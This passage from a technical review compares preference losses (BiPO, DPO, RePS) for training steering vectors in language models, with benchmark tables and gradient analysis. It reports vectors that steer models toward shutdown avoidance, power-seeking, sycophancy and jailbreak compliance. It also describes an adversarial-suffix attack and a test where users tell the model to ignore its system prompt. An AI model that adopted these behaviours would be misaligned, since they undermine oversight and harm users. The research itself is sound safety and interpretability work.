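| Accepting changes that make it less helpful, harmless and honest | 307 | 82 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| Hallucination | 700 | 200 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 2.64 |

BiPO covered a wider range than either difference vector on all of these and a fourth persona, the wish to avoid shutdown. The hallucination vector is much better at causing false statements than at preventing them, partly because the unsteered model already scores close to the minimum. For example, Llama agreed that NATO is a multinational rock band when the vector was added.

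To test truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained on 327 questions, pairing correct answers with incorrect ones, and tested on 409. The difference vectors barely changed the model's accuracy in picking true answers, while BiPO raised it substantially. The persona vectors barely changed Llama's accuracy on a sample of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was 0.459 without steering and between 0.454 and 0.460 with the vectors at factors of 1 and −1.

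The largest gap was in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Llama answered none of the 100 malicious test questions without steering or with either difference vector, but it answered 73 per cent with the BiPO vector. Subtracting the BiPO vector also defended against jailbreaking. A known attack that appends a string of odd characters to the question succeeded 16 per cent of the time on the unsteered model, 3 per cent with the free-form difference vector subtracted, and never with the BiPO vector subtracted.

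These results make a good case for training a vector instead of averaging activations, but two features of the comparison favour BiPO. Cao and colleagues compare the persona vectors at the same factors, from −2 to 2. Averaging fixes the length of a difference vector, whereas training can lengthen a vector as far as that lowers the loss, so some of BiPO's wider range may come from length alone. The judge also scores only the behaviour, not fluency or relevance. At a factor of 2, the model answered a question about erasing what it had learned with a page of pleading and stage directions for sobbing, which fits the description of the top score.

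None of the tests compares BiPO with a vector trained with plain likelihood. Cao and colleagues mention Subramani and colleagues' sentence vectors, but dismiss them as impractical because each sentence needs its own vector. The same likelihood loss could have trained one vector on all 642 power-seeking answers. Comparing that vector with BiPO's would have shown whether the gains came from the rejected responses or simply from training on output.

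Two further comparisons don't fill this gap. Putting five example answers in the prompt raised the wealth-seeking score to 1.68, and ten raised it to 1.63, both below the vector's 1.89 at a factor of 1. Combining five examples with the vector at a factor of 2 gave 3.40, compared with 2.59 for the vector alone. Cao and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter with DPO to seek power. Its range was narrower than the vector's, and applying it with a negative factor didn't reverse the behaviour. But they trained the adapter in only one direction, with two passes through the data, while they trained the standard BiPO vector in both directions, with twenty passes.

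### Gemini and the stronger prompt

Turner and Mark Kurzeja at Google DeepMind tried BiPO, which they called BiDPO, on two successive versions of Gemini 1.5. They hoped a vector trained on TruthfulQA would make the models more factual in general. On 1.5v1, their vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10 percentage points and mostly preserved other abilities. On the smaller Flash model, the best gain from 256 training questions was 16 points. Putting the same questions and answers in the prompt raised the score by only about 4 points, from 74.6 to 78.8 per cent.

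On 1.5v2 the vector did as well as before, with a rise from 75 to 92.6 per cent. But the prompt now reached 95 per cent, and a LoRA adapter trained on the same questions did at least as well. The vector had lost its advantage because the newer models were better at following instructions and learning from examples. Turner and Kurzeja ended the project and described the result as largely negative.

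Some of the early gains also didn't hold up. Those on HaluEval, a separate hallucination test, came from labels that marked wrong answers as correct. In free-form answers to TruthfulQA questions, the steered Flash model had won 56.6 per cent of comparisons on 1.5v1, but the vectors slightly lowered quality on 1.5v2. The researchers also came to doubt the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, because a vector could have learned simple patterns in how the wrong answers look, which would make higher scores weak evidence of factual accuracy.

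They also found that BiDPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally across a range of vector strengths, and recommended ordinary DPO, the simpler loss. Cao and colleagues saw a small advantage for the random sign, but they measured persona scores at both extremes, where uneven responses matter most. There is little reason to prefer BiPO for steering in a single direction.

### Vectors for a study of human-AI relationships

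Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) put BiPO to a more demanding use in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. To study how people respond to an AI that behaves like a friend, they needed to vary that behaviour in small, reliable steps. They trained BiPO vectors on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the chosen responses the assistant is warm, jokes, claims feelings and experiences, and tries to build a relationship, while in the rejected responses it is cool and functional.

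Three language models, including Llama-3.1-70B itself, wrote the test cases, and another model filtered them for quality. The researchers continued conversations from both chosen and rejected replies, so the vector had to work whatever the assistant had said earlier. This gave 15,896 training examples, about 25 times as many as Cao and colleagues had for a persona. The researchers trained 32 vectors and picked one at layer 31 of the larger model because it steered strongly and kept the text coherent.

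In a trial with 297 people, ratings of relationship-seeking rose steadily with the factor, while coherence showed no significant trend between −1 and 1. Changing the factor by one unit moved an automatic score by 2.39 points out of 10. Equivalent changes in a written instruction moved it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. These models differ from the steered one, so the gap may not come entirely from the method. When users asked the assistant to change its manner halfway through a conversation, the score shifted by less than 0.25 points at factors of ±1.5, compared with about 4 points for the prompted models.

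Kirk and colleagues then tested five steering strengths between −1 and 1 in two randomised trials, one with 2,028 adults over four weeks and one with 1,506 adults in a single session. People found the assistant most engaging at 0.5 and less engaging at 1. The researchers could hardly have detected this pattern without fine control over the strength.

The vector also had an unintended effect on sycophancy, which rose from 36.9 per cent at a factor of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at 1.5. On most of twelve standard benchmarks, scores stayed within 2 to 5 per cent of the unsteered model for factors between −1 and 1. Warm and flattering replies probably overlap in the training pairs, and a loss that only separates warm from cool can't separate warmth from flattery, so adding more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help.

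Other researchers have changed the form of the vector but kept the loss. *YaPO* (2026) trains it in the much wider feature space of a frozen sparse autoencoder. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* learns one direction for all tutors and a separate strength for each, using pairs built from individual turns of tutoring dialogues.

### Two answers within the model's reach

In the successful cases, the two responses in each training pair differ in the behaviour being steered, and the frozen model could plausibly have written either. For example, a question about becoming president has an eager answer and a modest one, a question about a popular myth has an answer that repeats the myth and one that corrects it, and a lonely user's message has a warm reply and a formal one.

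DPO's original recipe had this property by design. Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model, or from a model close to it. For their sentiment experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and sorted these into pairs by how positive they were. When the pairs come from elsewhere, they advise first training the reference on the chosen responses by plain likelihood, which isn't possible if the model's weights are frozen.

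The weights in the gradient suggest why it matters. Suppose the rejected response is a complaint with a log-likelihood of −40, and the chosen one is matching praise at −43. A change of 3 in the margin makes them equally likely, and at β = 0.1 the gradient weight is still 85 per cent of its initial value. Now suppose the rejected response is a plain list of noble houses at −80, and the chosen one is casino prose at −200. Once the margin has grown by 30, the weight has fallen to a tenth of its initial value, yet the log-likelihood of the casino prose is still 90 lower than that of the list. The loss is low, but the model still writes lists. A larger steering factor can strengthen the vector's effect, but training gave no feedback on the results at that strength. BiPO's low scores on AxBench, where many chosen responses start out this improbable, fit this explanation.

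The random sign adds another difficulty for such concepts. Avoiding power has its own vocabulary and arguments, so −v can be trained toward a distinct behaviour. But the opposite of mentioning casinos is an ordinary answer, which the frozen model already produces, and about half of BiPO's updates go into making that answer more ordinary. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, writing that suitable pairs for mathematical ability aren't straightforward to construct.

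Jailbreaking looks like an exception, since the unsteered Llama never complied. But the helpful answers in those training pairs came from a copy of the same model that Cao and colleagues had fine-tuned on a small set of harmful instructions. These answers may be improbable in large part because of their first few words, where a refusal would normally begin, and the rest may be fairly likely once the answer has started. Comparing the frozen model's log-likelihoods token by token would test this and show more generally how close a pair has to be for DPO to work.

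## Losses without a reference model, and their tests against plain likelihood

Wu and colleagues suspect that BiPO fails at drastic steering because of its reference model. They want answers the frozen model would almost never write, such as a reply to a programming question that brings in the Golden Gate Bridge. BiPO measures change against that same frozen model, and they think this keeps the chosen answer's likelihood too close to its starting value. Their loss, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops this baseline and compares the steered model's log-likelihoods directly. In their tests, RePS scored far above BiPO and usually a little above plain likelihood training.

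### How the reference cuts training short

Suppose the chosen answer's log-likelihood under the frozen model is 150 nats below the rejected answer's (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). Let g be the chosen answer's current log-likelihood minus the rejected answer's, and let g₀ = −150 be the same difference in the frozen model. DPO weights the pair by σ(−β(g − g₀)). Without a reference model, the weight is σ(−βg).

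| Gain so far | Gap g | DPO, β = 0.1 | No reference, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −150 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 | −100 | 0.007 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 100 | −50 | 0.00005 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 150 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 180 | 30 | almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

With DPO at β = 0.1, a gain of 50 nats cuts the pair's weight from 0.5 to about 0.007, even if the chosen answer is still 100 nats behind the rejected one. Without the reference, the pair keeps nearly its full weight until the chosen answer has almost caught up. AdamW doesn't fully make up for the shrinking gradient, because it scales each update by a long average of past gradients, and the large early gradients stay in that average during a run of one or two hundred updates.

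So the arithmetic supports Wu and colleagues where the chosen answer is very improbable. But a smaller β keeps DPO's weight high for longer, as the last column shows. They fixed BiPO's β at 0.1 and tuned the batch size, learning rate, number of epochs, dropout and layer. Their comparison therefore can't show whether BiPO's reference model had to be removed or a smaller β would have been enough.

The reference model hardly matters for closely matched pairs. If the log-probability of a complaint starts 3 nats above that of the praise, the initial weight at β = 0.1 is 0.50 with the reference model and 0.57 without it.

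### SimPO: average log-likelihoods and a fixed target

RePS borrows from Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in 2024 for tuning a model's own weights. Its loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻ | x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. The loss compares average log-likelihoods per token, and the target margin γ sets how far ahead the chosen answer should be. The documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, gives a typical β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of at most 1.5. At β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair's weight falls to one half when the chosen answer leads by 0.5 nats per token. This β looks large beside DPO's 0.1, but it multiplies an average. For two answers of 100 tokens each, it acts like a β of 0.02 on the sums.

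Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, give the reference-free loss a derivation much like DPO's. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different responses. The best possible model is then

p*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with no p₀ in it. Solving for the reward and subtracting removes Z(x), as in DPO, and leaves a difference between two plain log-likelihoods.

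In the earlier example with two restaurant reviews, the KL version at β = 1 raised the probability of praise from 0.2 to 0.40. The entropy version brings it to 0.73 regardless of the starting probability.

Length normalisation and the target margin γ don't follow from this derivation, and Çağatan and Akgün describe both as practical additions. SimPO divides the log-likelihood by response length because raw log-likelihoods without a reference are prone to severe exploitation of length. The margin γ replaces the separate baseline g₀ that DPO's reference gives each pair with a fixed value for all pairs.

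Removing the KL penalty can lead a model to overoptimise the reward, at least when it trains on answers it generates itself. Çağatan and Akgün used reinforcement learning to train three Pythia models, of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise forum posts. With the entropy bonus, all three overoptimised the reward at a learning rate that normally suits KL-penalised training. Stable runs did about as well without the bonus. They suspect that SimPO avoids the problem because it trains on a fixed set of answers and has a target margin. Steering losses also train on fixed answers, so the result is only weak evidence of a similar risk for them, but it does show that an entropy bonus doesn't reliably prevent overoptimisation.

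### What summed log-likelihoods do to length

A loss that sums log-probabilities over tokens can reward a general change in likelihood as if it were a preference. If a vector raises every token's log-probability by 0.1 nats, a chosen answer of 60 tokens gains 6 nats and a rejected answer of 20 tokens gains 2. The margin grows by 4 nats, although the vector encodes nothing about how the answers differ. If the loss averages over tokens instead, both answers gain 0.1 nats per token and the margin stays the same. When the chosen answers are shorter, a summed loss rewards a vector that makes every token less likely.

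DPO's reference doesn't prevent this, because the 6 and the 2 are already changes relative to the frozen model. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* reports what looks like a real case. It uses online maths conversations from 21 tutors. In each pair, a particular tutor wrote the chosen response, and the rejected one comes from a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on all the tutors, which stands in for an average tutor. The loss is DPO with summed log-likelihoods and β = 1, and the vector acts at the last layer.

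At full strength, the vector made the model's messages longer. The researchers attribute this to the summed log-likelihoods, since long tutor messages can produce larger margins than short ones and so push the vector towards continuing instead of stopping. They corrected for this after training by lowering the steering factor.

| Result over all turns | Unsteered | Factor 0.5 | Strongest factor |
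|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the real tutor (ROUGE-L) | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.159 |
| Judge prefers steered message for tutor's style | – | 0.539 | 0.582 |

Turning the factor down weakens all of the vector's effects, so it restores the word overlap but loses some of the tutor's style. Averaging the log-likelihoods in the loss might have kept the style without the extra length, and a run with only that change would test the explanation. The judge may also favour long messages, as Wu and colleagues suspect theirs does, in which case part of its preference at full strength is a preference for length.

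The effect also depended on where a message came in the conversation. In the middle of a session, steering raised the similarity in meaning to the real tutor's message from 0.385 to 0.426, but in the opening turns similarity fell from 0.392 to 0.321. Greetings are much the same for every tutor, so adding a personal style can do little to increase the similarity, while making the message too long can reduce it considerably.

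### RePS: adding the vector and projecting it out

RePS keeps SimPO's averages and drops γ. Like BiPO, it has a positive and a negative half, but each update uses both. For the positive half, the trainer adds the vector v at a factor f, drawn at random from a fixed list of positive values, and computes

D⁺ = (β⁺/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x; fv) − (1/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻ | x; fv).

The weight β⁺ comes from the frozen model p₀:

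β⁺ = max(log p₀(y⁻ | x) − log p₀(y⁺ | x), 1).

A chosen answer that starts 150 nats behind the rejected one gets a β⁺ of 150, and one that starts level or ahead gets 1. The name "reference-free" is slightly misleading, because the trainer still needs the frozen model's log-likelihoods. RePS uses them to weight the chosen answer, while DPO uses them as the baseline for measuring progress.

The negative half swaps the two answers, so the ordinary answer should win. BiPO would subtract v here. RePS instead removes whatever part of the activation already points along v:

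h becomes h − [max(h·v, 0)/‖v‖²] v.

If h is (3, 1) and v is (2, 0), removing the part of h that lies along v gives (0, 1). If h is (−3, 1), it already points away from v and doesn't change. Removal makes more sense than subtraction for concepts such as online gambling, because the aim is only an ordinary answer. LoRA and LoReFT have no single direction to remove, so RePS uses negative factors for them.

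With the vector projected out, the second comparison is

D⁻ = (β⁻/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻ | x; v removed) − (1/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x; v removed).

Its weight β⁻ mirrors β⁺ and is nearly always 1, because the frozen model already favours the ordinary answer. The full loss is −log σ(D⁺) − log σ(D⁻).

### A preference loss that behaves like likelihood training

Wu and colleagues leave open why RePS does better than plain likelihood training. A calculation that isn't in their paper suggests the two losses may be much more similar than their formulas look.

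Suppose two answers have 100 tokens each. In the frozen model, the rejected one has a log-likelihood of −50 and the chosen one −200, or −0.5 and −2 per token. The formula for β⁺ uses the summed log-likelihoods, which gives 150. If the vector has little effect at first, D⁺ is 150 × (−2) + 0.5, or −299.5. The pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−D⁺), which is 1 to many decimal places.

The weight falls to one half only when D⁺ reaches zero. If the rejected answer stays at −0.5 per token, the chosen answer must rise to −0.5/150, or about −0.003 per token. Its tokens would then need a typical probability of 0.997, which a vector could reach only by memorising the text. Even if training lowered the rejected answer to −5 per token, the chosen answer's tokens would still need a typical probability of 0.967.

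So the weight stays at about 1 throughout training, and the gradient of the positive half is close to

−β⁺ ∇[log p(y⁺ | x; fv)/|y⁺|] + ∇[log p(y⁻ | x; fv)/|y⁻|].

The first term is the gradient of plain likelihood training, averaged over tokens and multiplied by 150. The second pushes the rejected answer down with a weight of 1. Apart from this small correction, the positive half is likelihood training with unequal weights on the examples. A chosen answer that starts 150 nats behind gets three times the weight of one that starts 50 nats behind. AdamW can cancel a factor common to all pairs, but not these differences in weight between pairs.

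Near the start of training, D⁻ in the negative half is about −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so the pair's weight there is σ(−1.5) ≈ 0.18, compared with 150 for the chosen answer in the positive half. The positive half therefore determines how training moves the vector, unless the model's output is vastly more sensitive to projecting v out than to adding it.

The result would be different if the code computed β⁺ from averages, as the rest of the loss does. The published formula specifies sums, but a small change in the implementation would produce another loss:

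| Same pair of answers | β⁺ from sums | β⁺ from averages |
|---|---|---|
| β⁺ | 150 | 1.5 |
| D⁺ at the start | −299.5 | −2.5 |
| Pair's weight at the start | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Typical token probability in the chosen answer at half weight | 0.997 | 0.72 |
| Push on chosen answer relative to rejected | 150 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

When RePS uses average log-probabilities per token, it is a true preference loss. It pushes the rejected answer down two-thirds as hard as it pushes the chosen one up, and the pair can reach half weight without memorisation. For example, the chosen answer's average could rise from −2 to −1 while the rejected answer's falls from −0.5 to −1.5.

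*RePO* (2025) shows that raising β without limit in SimPO turns the smooth weighting into a switch, so a pair counts fully until it reaches the target and not at all afterwards. A large β⁺ in RePS also sharpens the switch, but because it multiplies only the chosen answer's term, it moves the switch to a point that ordinary text never reaches.

Wu and colleagues found that vectors trained with RePS and with plain likelihood point in similar directions, which fits the summed version. But they also tried leaving out the negative half and rejected that variant because of its scores. Under the summed version, removing the negative half should have changed almost nothing. The test used only a small development set, so the difference could have been noise.

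### RePS against plain likelihood on AxBench

Wu and colleagues compared the losses on 500 concepts for each Gemma-2 column below and on 100 concepts for the two Gemma-3 models. The scores measure steering on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Intervention and loss | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
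| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector, likelihood | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |
| LoRA, likelihood | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
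| LoReFT, BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 | – | – |
| LoReFT, likelihood | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

(The layers describe the concept sets and, for vectors only, where the intervention acts.)

RePS beats plain likelihood in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Its largest gain for a steering vector is on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, where it scores 0.892 and plain likelihood scores 0.788. BiPO scores 0.217 there, and prompting scores 1.075. Prompting also wins by a wide margin on both Gemma-3 models. Gemma-2-2B is the only model on which some of the trained interventions beat prompting.

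Both exceptions are with LoReFT. Likelihood is ahead by 0.010 on one Gemma-2-2B set and by 0.063 on Gemma-3-12B. The biggest gap in favour of RePS, on Gemma-3-27B, is also with LoReFT, but it means little. Both LoReFT scores there are poor compared with a simple vector's 1.2, and Wu and colleagues say they excluded LoReFT from benchmarking at that size because tuning it would have taken too many runs, although their results include the scores.

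On Gemma-3, the gains for vectors and LoRA are between 0.007 and 0.041, all smaller than the 0.05 by which repeated runs can differ. The gains on Gemma-2, 0.093 and 0.104, are harder to explain by this variation. Averaging over 500 concepts removes much of the noise in the judge's scores, but all 500 share one choice of hyperparameters, so a lucky choice would raise the whole average.

That choice rested on only three concepts. Wu and colleagues trained RePS vectors on ten randomly drawn concepts and kept the three whose scores best tracked the average. They then searched the same grid for every loss, with the same number of runs. Selecting the concepts this way may have slightly favoured RePS in the search, since nobody checked whether the three were equally representative for likelihood training.

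The search also selected very different amounts of training for the two losses. For vectors on Gemma-2-2B, it selected 18 passes through the 72 pairs in batches of 6 for RePS, or 216 updates, and 6 passes in batches of 12 for likelihood, or 36 updates. On Gemma-3-12B, where RePS made fewer updates than likelihood (72 against 108), its lead shrank to 0.011. Training length may account for some of the gaps, but not all of them, because RePS won with LoRA on Gemma-2-9B despite making 36 updates against 108 for likelihood.

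Improvements to likelihood training raised scores more than the switch to RePS did. The original AxBench included ReFT-r1, another rank-one intervention trained with a likelihood loss, which scored 0.630 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The newer likelihood-trained vector, with a changed setup that includes varying the factor during training, scores 0.788, a gain of 0.158. Replacing the likelihood loss with RePS adds another 0.104, bringing the score to 0.892. A single vector can score higher still. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, HyperSteer, a 2025 method that uses a second network to produce steering vectors, reaches 1.091 on the same concepts, slightly above prompting.

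### Why BiPO scores so low

The gap between BiPO and both other losses is far too large to be noise. On three of the four Gemma-2 sets, BiPO's vector even scores below DiffMean. But BiPO and RePS differ in several ways besides the reference model, including length normalisation, β⁺, projection and the factors used in training.

Wu and colleagues trained BiPO only at a factor of 1, while the other losses used factors from 2 to 20 for vectors on Gemma-2. Trained vectors usually have a length between 20 and 30, and they chose the range so that this length times the factor roughly matches the size of the model's activations. If BiPO's vectors have a similar length, they shifted the activations only about a tenth as far during training as the other losses' vectors did on average. At test time, they tried BiPO at factors up to 10, far above its training factor.

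With LoRA, the other losses trained at factors from 0.2 to 2, with an average of 1.1, so BiPO's factor of 1 was typical. BiPO still scored only 0.209 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, compared with 0.578 for likelihood. A mismatched factor therefore can't be the main reason BiPO failed with LoRA, and it probably isn't the only reason BiPO failed with vectors.

In 2026, Xu and colleagues tried a DPO-style loss, based on BiPO, with the same model, Gemma-2-9B. Their tests included two-choice questions that measure psychopathic tendencies, open-ended questions about power, and ten AxBench concepts. The table shows the results for a steering vector at layer 20.

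| Loss | Two-way choice, per cent | Power-seeking, 0–4 | AxBench concept mark, 0–2 | AxBench steering score, 0–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50 | 1.87 | 0.475 | 0.495 |
| DPO-style | 99 | 1.93 | 0.575 | 0.631 |
| Plain likelihood | 97 | 3.30 | 1.700 | 1.449 |
| RePS | 98 | 3.61 | 1.700 | 1.555 |

With the DPO-style vector, the model almost always chose correctly between two options, but its open-ended answers barely changed. LoRA and a direct update to some of the model's weights showed the same pattern, with power-seeking scores of 1.87 and 1.91.

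Summing log-likelihoods over tokens may explain part of this. At β = 0.1, a pair loses most of its weight once its margin has grown by 30 nats. That is far more than enough to reverse a choice between single-token answers, but across two 150-token answers it is only 0.1 nats per token, if each answer contributes half the gain. Training can then nearly stop before the model's writing changes much.

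The power-seeking result fits the argument about improbable answers poorly. An eager answer to a question about power is much less strange than casino prose about noble houses, and BiPO did make Llama-2-7b-chat more power-seeking in Cao and colleagues' tests. Either Gemma-2-9B assigns such answers a much lower probability than Llama did, or something else in the new setup made the loss less effective. Xu and colleagues largely follow Wu and colleagues' default settings, so the replication may share a weakness in how Wu and colleagues trained BiPO. It confirms that the DPO-style loss fails under such settings but doesn't establish why.

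The same experiments give RePS another small lead over plain likelihood on open-ended text. For vectors on Qwen-2.5-7B, RePS scored 1.641 on AxBench and likelihood 1.580, while on the two-way choice likelihood led by 97 per cent to 88. These AxBench averages come from ten concepts with eight test questions each. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7, each average has a standard error of about 0.08, so neither this lead nor the one on Gemma-2-9B is reliable by itself. (The best vectors in the study came from SPLIT, which adds likelihood terms to a margin.)

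### Keeping a concept out

Half of the RePS loss trains suppression, so RePS should have an advantage when the task is to keep a concept out of the answer. Wu and colleagues tested this with instructions rewritten to invite the concept. They replaced the concept mark with 2 minus that mark, so an answer scores well if it avoids the concept and stays fluent and on topic. They used the same vectors as before, with a negative factor.

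| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.397 | 1.396 | 1.447 | 1.431 | 1.297 | 1.258 |
| Vector, likelihood | 1.211 | 0.936 | 1.154 | 0.862 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
| Vector, RePS | 1.205 | 0.929 | 1.100 | 0.834 | 1.035 | 1.031 |

Likelihood training is slightly ahead on all four Gemma-2 sets, although it never included suppression. RePS leads by about 0.1 on both Gemma-3 models. RePS trained for suppression by projecting the vector out, but the test subtracts it. This mismatch may partly explain the near tie on Gemma-2. The calculation with summed log-likelihoods also predicts a near tie, since the negative half would then have almost no influence on the vector.

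Prompting does best here, but a user can try to override a prompt. Wu and colleagues repeated the test with 20 formatting rules, such as including at least four hashtags. The system prompt forbade the behaviour, and the user told the model to ignore the system prompt. With the prohibition before the user's message, prompting scored 0.427 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.275 on the 27B model. Placing it after the message lowered the scores to 0.171 and 0.135. The RePS vectors scored 0.870 and 0.734, and the likelihood vectors 0.728 and 0.700.

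RePS did better than likelihood in five of the six settings under this attack, while likelihood did better in five of six without it, on the same 20 rules. Wu and colleagues take the first result as a hint that RePS generalises better to unfamiliar inputs, but with so few rules and one seed, it is only suggestive. They didn't test the likelihood vector under their other attack, in which the prompt contains up to 200 example answers that break the rule. Under that attack, the RePS vector held up about as well as a prohibition placed after the user's message and much better than one placed before it.

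## Why the chosen response can become less likely during training

DPO and similar losses reward a wider gap between the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, so the loss can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses while the loss also falls.

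*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a clear case of the chosen response becoming less likely. The table shows average log-likelihoods for GPT-2 Medium during DPO training on 100 pairs of chat responses.

| Passes through the data | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

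The log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 61 nats, but that of the rejected ones fell by 178, so the margin kept growing. A log-likelihood can't go above zero, so a chosen response that starts at −43 can add at most 43 nats to the margin, while lowering the log-likelihood of a rejected response can widen the margin without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the probability of the chosen one.

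### Two gradients and one set of parameters

A steering vector affects both responses at once, as do a model's full weights. Let g_w be the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood with respect to the trained parameters, and g_l the same gradient for the rejected response (w and l stand for winner and loser). A DPO step moves the parameters by ε(g_w − g_l), where the small positive number ε combines the learning rate with the pair's weight. To first order, each log-likelihood changes by the dot product of its own gradient with this step:

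chosen: ε(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

rejected: ε(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

margin: ε‖g_w − g_l‖²

The change in the margin is a squared length, so it is never negative. But the chosen response becomes less likely whenever g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖². *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives this condition and calls the coupling between the two responses gradient entanglement.

Take an intervention with only two trainable numbers, and let g_w = (1, 1) and g_l = (2, 1). The dot product is 3 and ‖g_w‖² is 2, so the condition holds. With ε = 1, the two losses have these effects:

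| Loss | Step | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Plain likelihood | (1, 1) | +2 | +3 | −1 |

Suppose the chosen response is praise for a restaurant and the rejected one is a complaint. The first number might control how readily the model writes short reviews of any kind, and raising it might increase the likelihood of the complaint more than that of the praise. DPO would then lower this number, making both reviews less likely, whereas likelihood training would raise it, making both more likely.

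A mild version of the second failure occurs in practice. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked the likelihood of the rejected responses while training only on the chosen ones. It rose slightly at first, then fell.

Equivalently, the chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds ‖g_w‖/‖g_l‖. In the example, the cosine is 0.95 and the ratio is 0.63. A cosine is never more than 1, so however similar the two responses are, the chosen one can become less likely only if the rejected one has the longer gradient.

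Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, extend the analysis to losses that weight the two gradients differently. When g_w·g_l is positive, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if the chosen weight divided by the rejected weight lies between

g_w·g_l / ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖² / g_w·g_l.

In the example, this range runs from 1.5 to 1.67. DPO's ratio of 1 is below the range, so both responses become less likely. Plain likelihood training gives the rejected response no weight, so its ratio is infinite and both responses become more likely. RePS with summed log-likelihoods has a ratio of 150 to 1 and would also make both more likely.

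In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) computed the gradients for a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers by different language models to the same prompts. The dot product was positive for 71.4 per cent of the test pairs. Displacement also requires the product to exceed ‖g_w‖², which it doesn't for some of these pairs. Some pairs are almost impossible to separate. In one, both answers are "Female." After DPO, the average log-likelihood of chosen responses had fallen on the test pairs too, so the effect isn't limited to the training examples.

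The condition can start to hold partway through training. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the chosen response slowly became more likely, then less likely. The softmax derivative suggests why. As the rejected response's tokens become less likely, their probabilities move further from 1, and g_l tends to grow. The chosen response's gradient shrinks as that response becomes more likely, and both changes favour displacement.

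### Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never"

Displacement can be severe even without long responses that share many tokens. Razin and colleagues produced it with single-token responses. However, in tests with GPT-2 small on sentiment pairs, *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* finds that the chosen response became more likely only when each response was a single token.

Each prompt in the experiment contains a statement and a question about whether the model agrees with it. Training began with one pass of plain likelihood training on the wanted tokens, followed by DPO on a single prompt with one chosen and one rejected token. The table gives the chosen token's probability before and after its largest drop, averaged over ten prompts.

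| Model | Training pair | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
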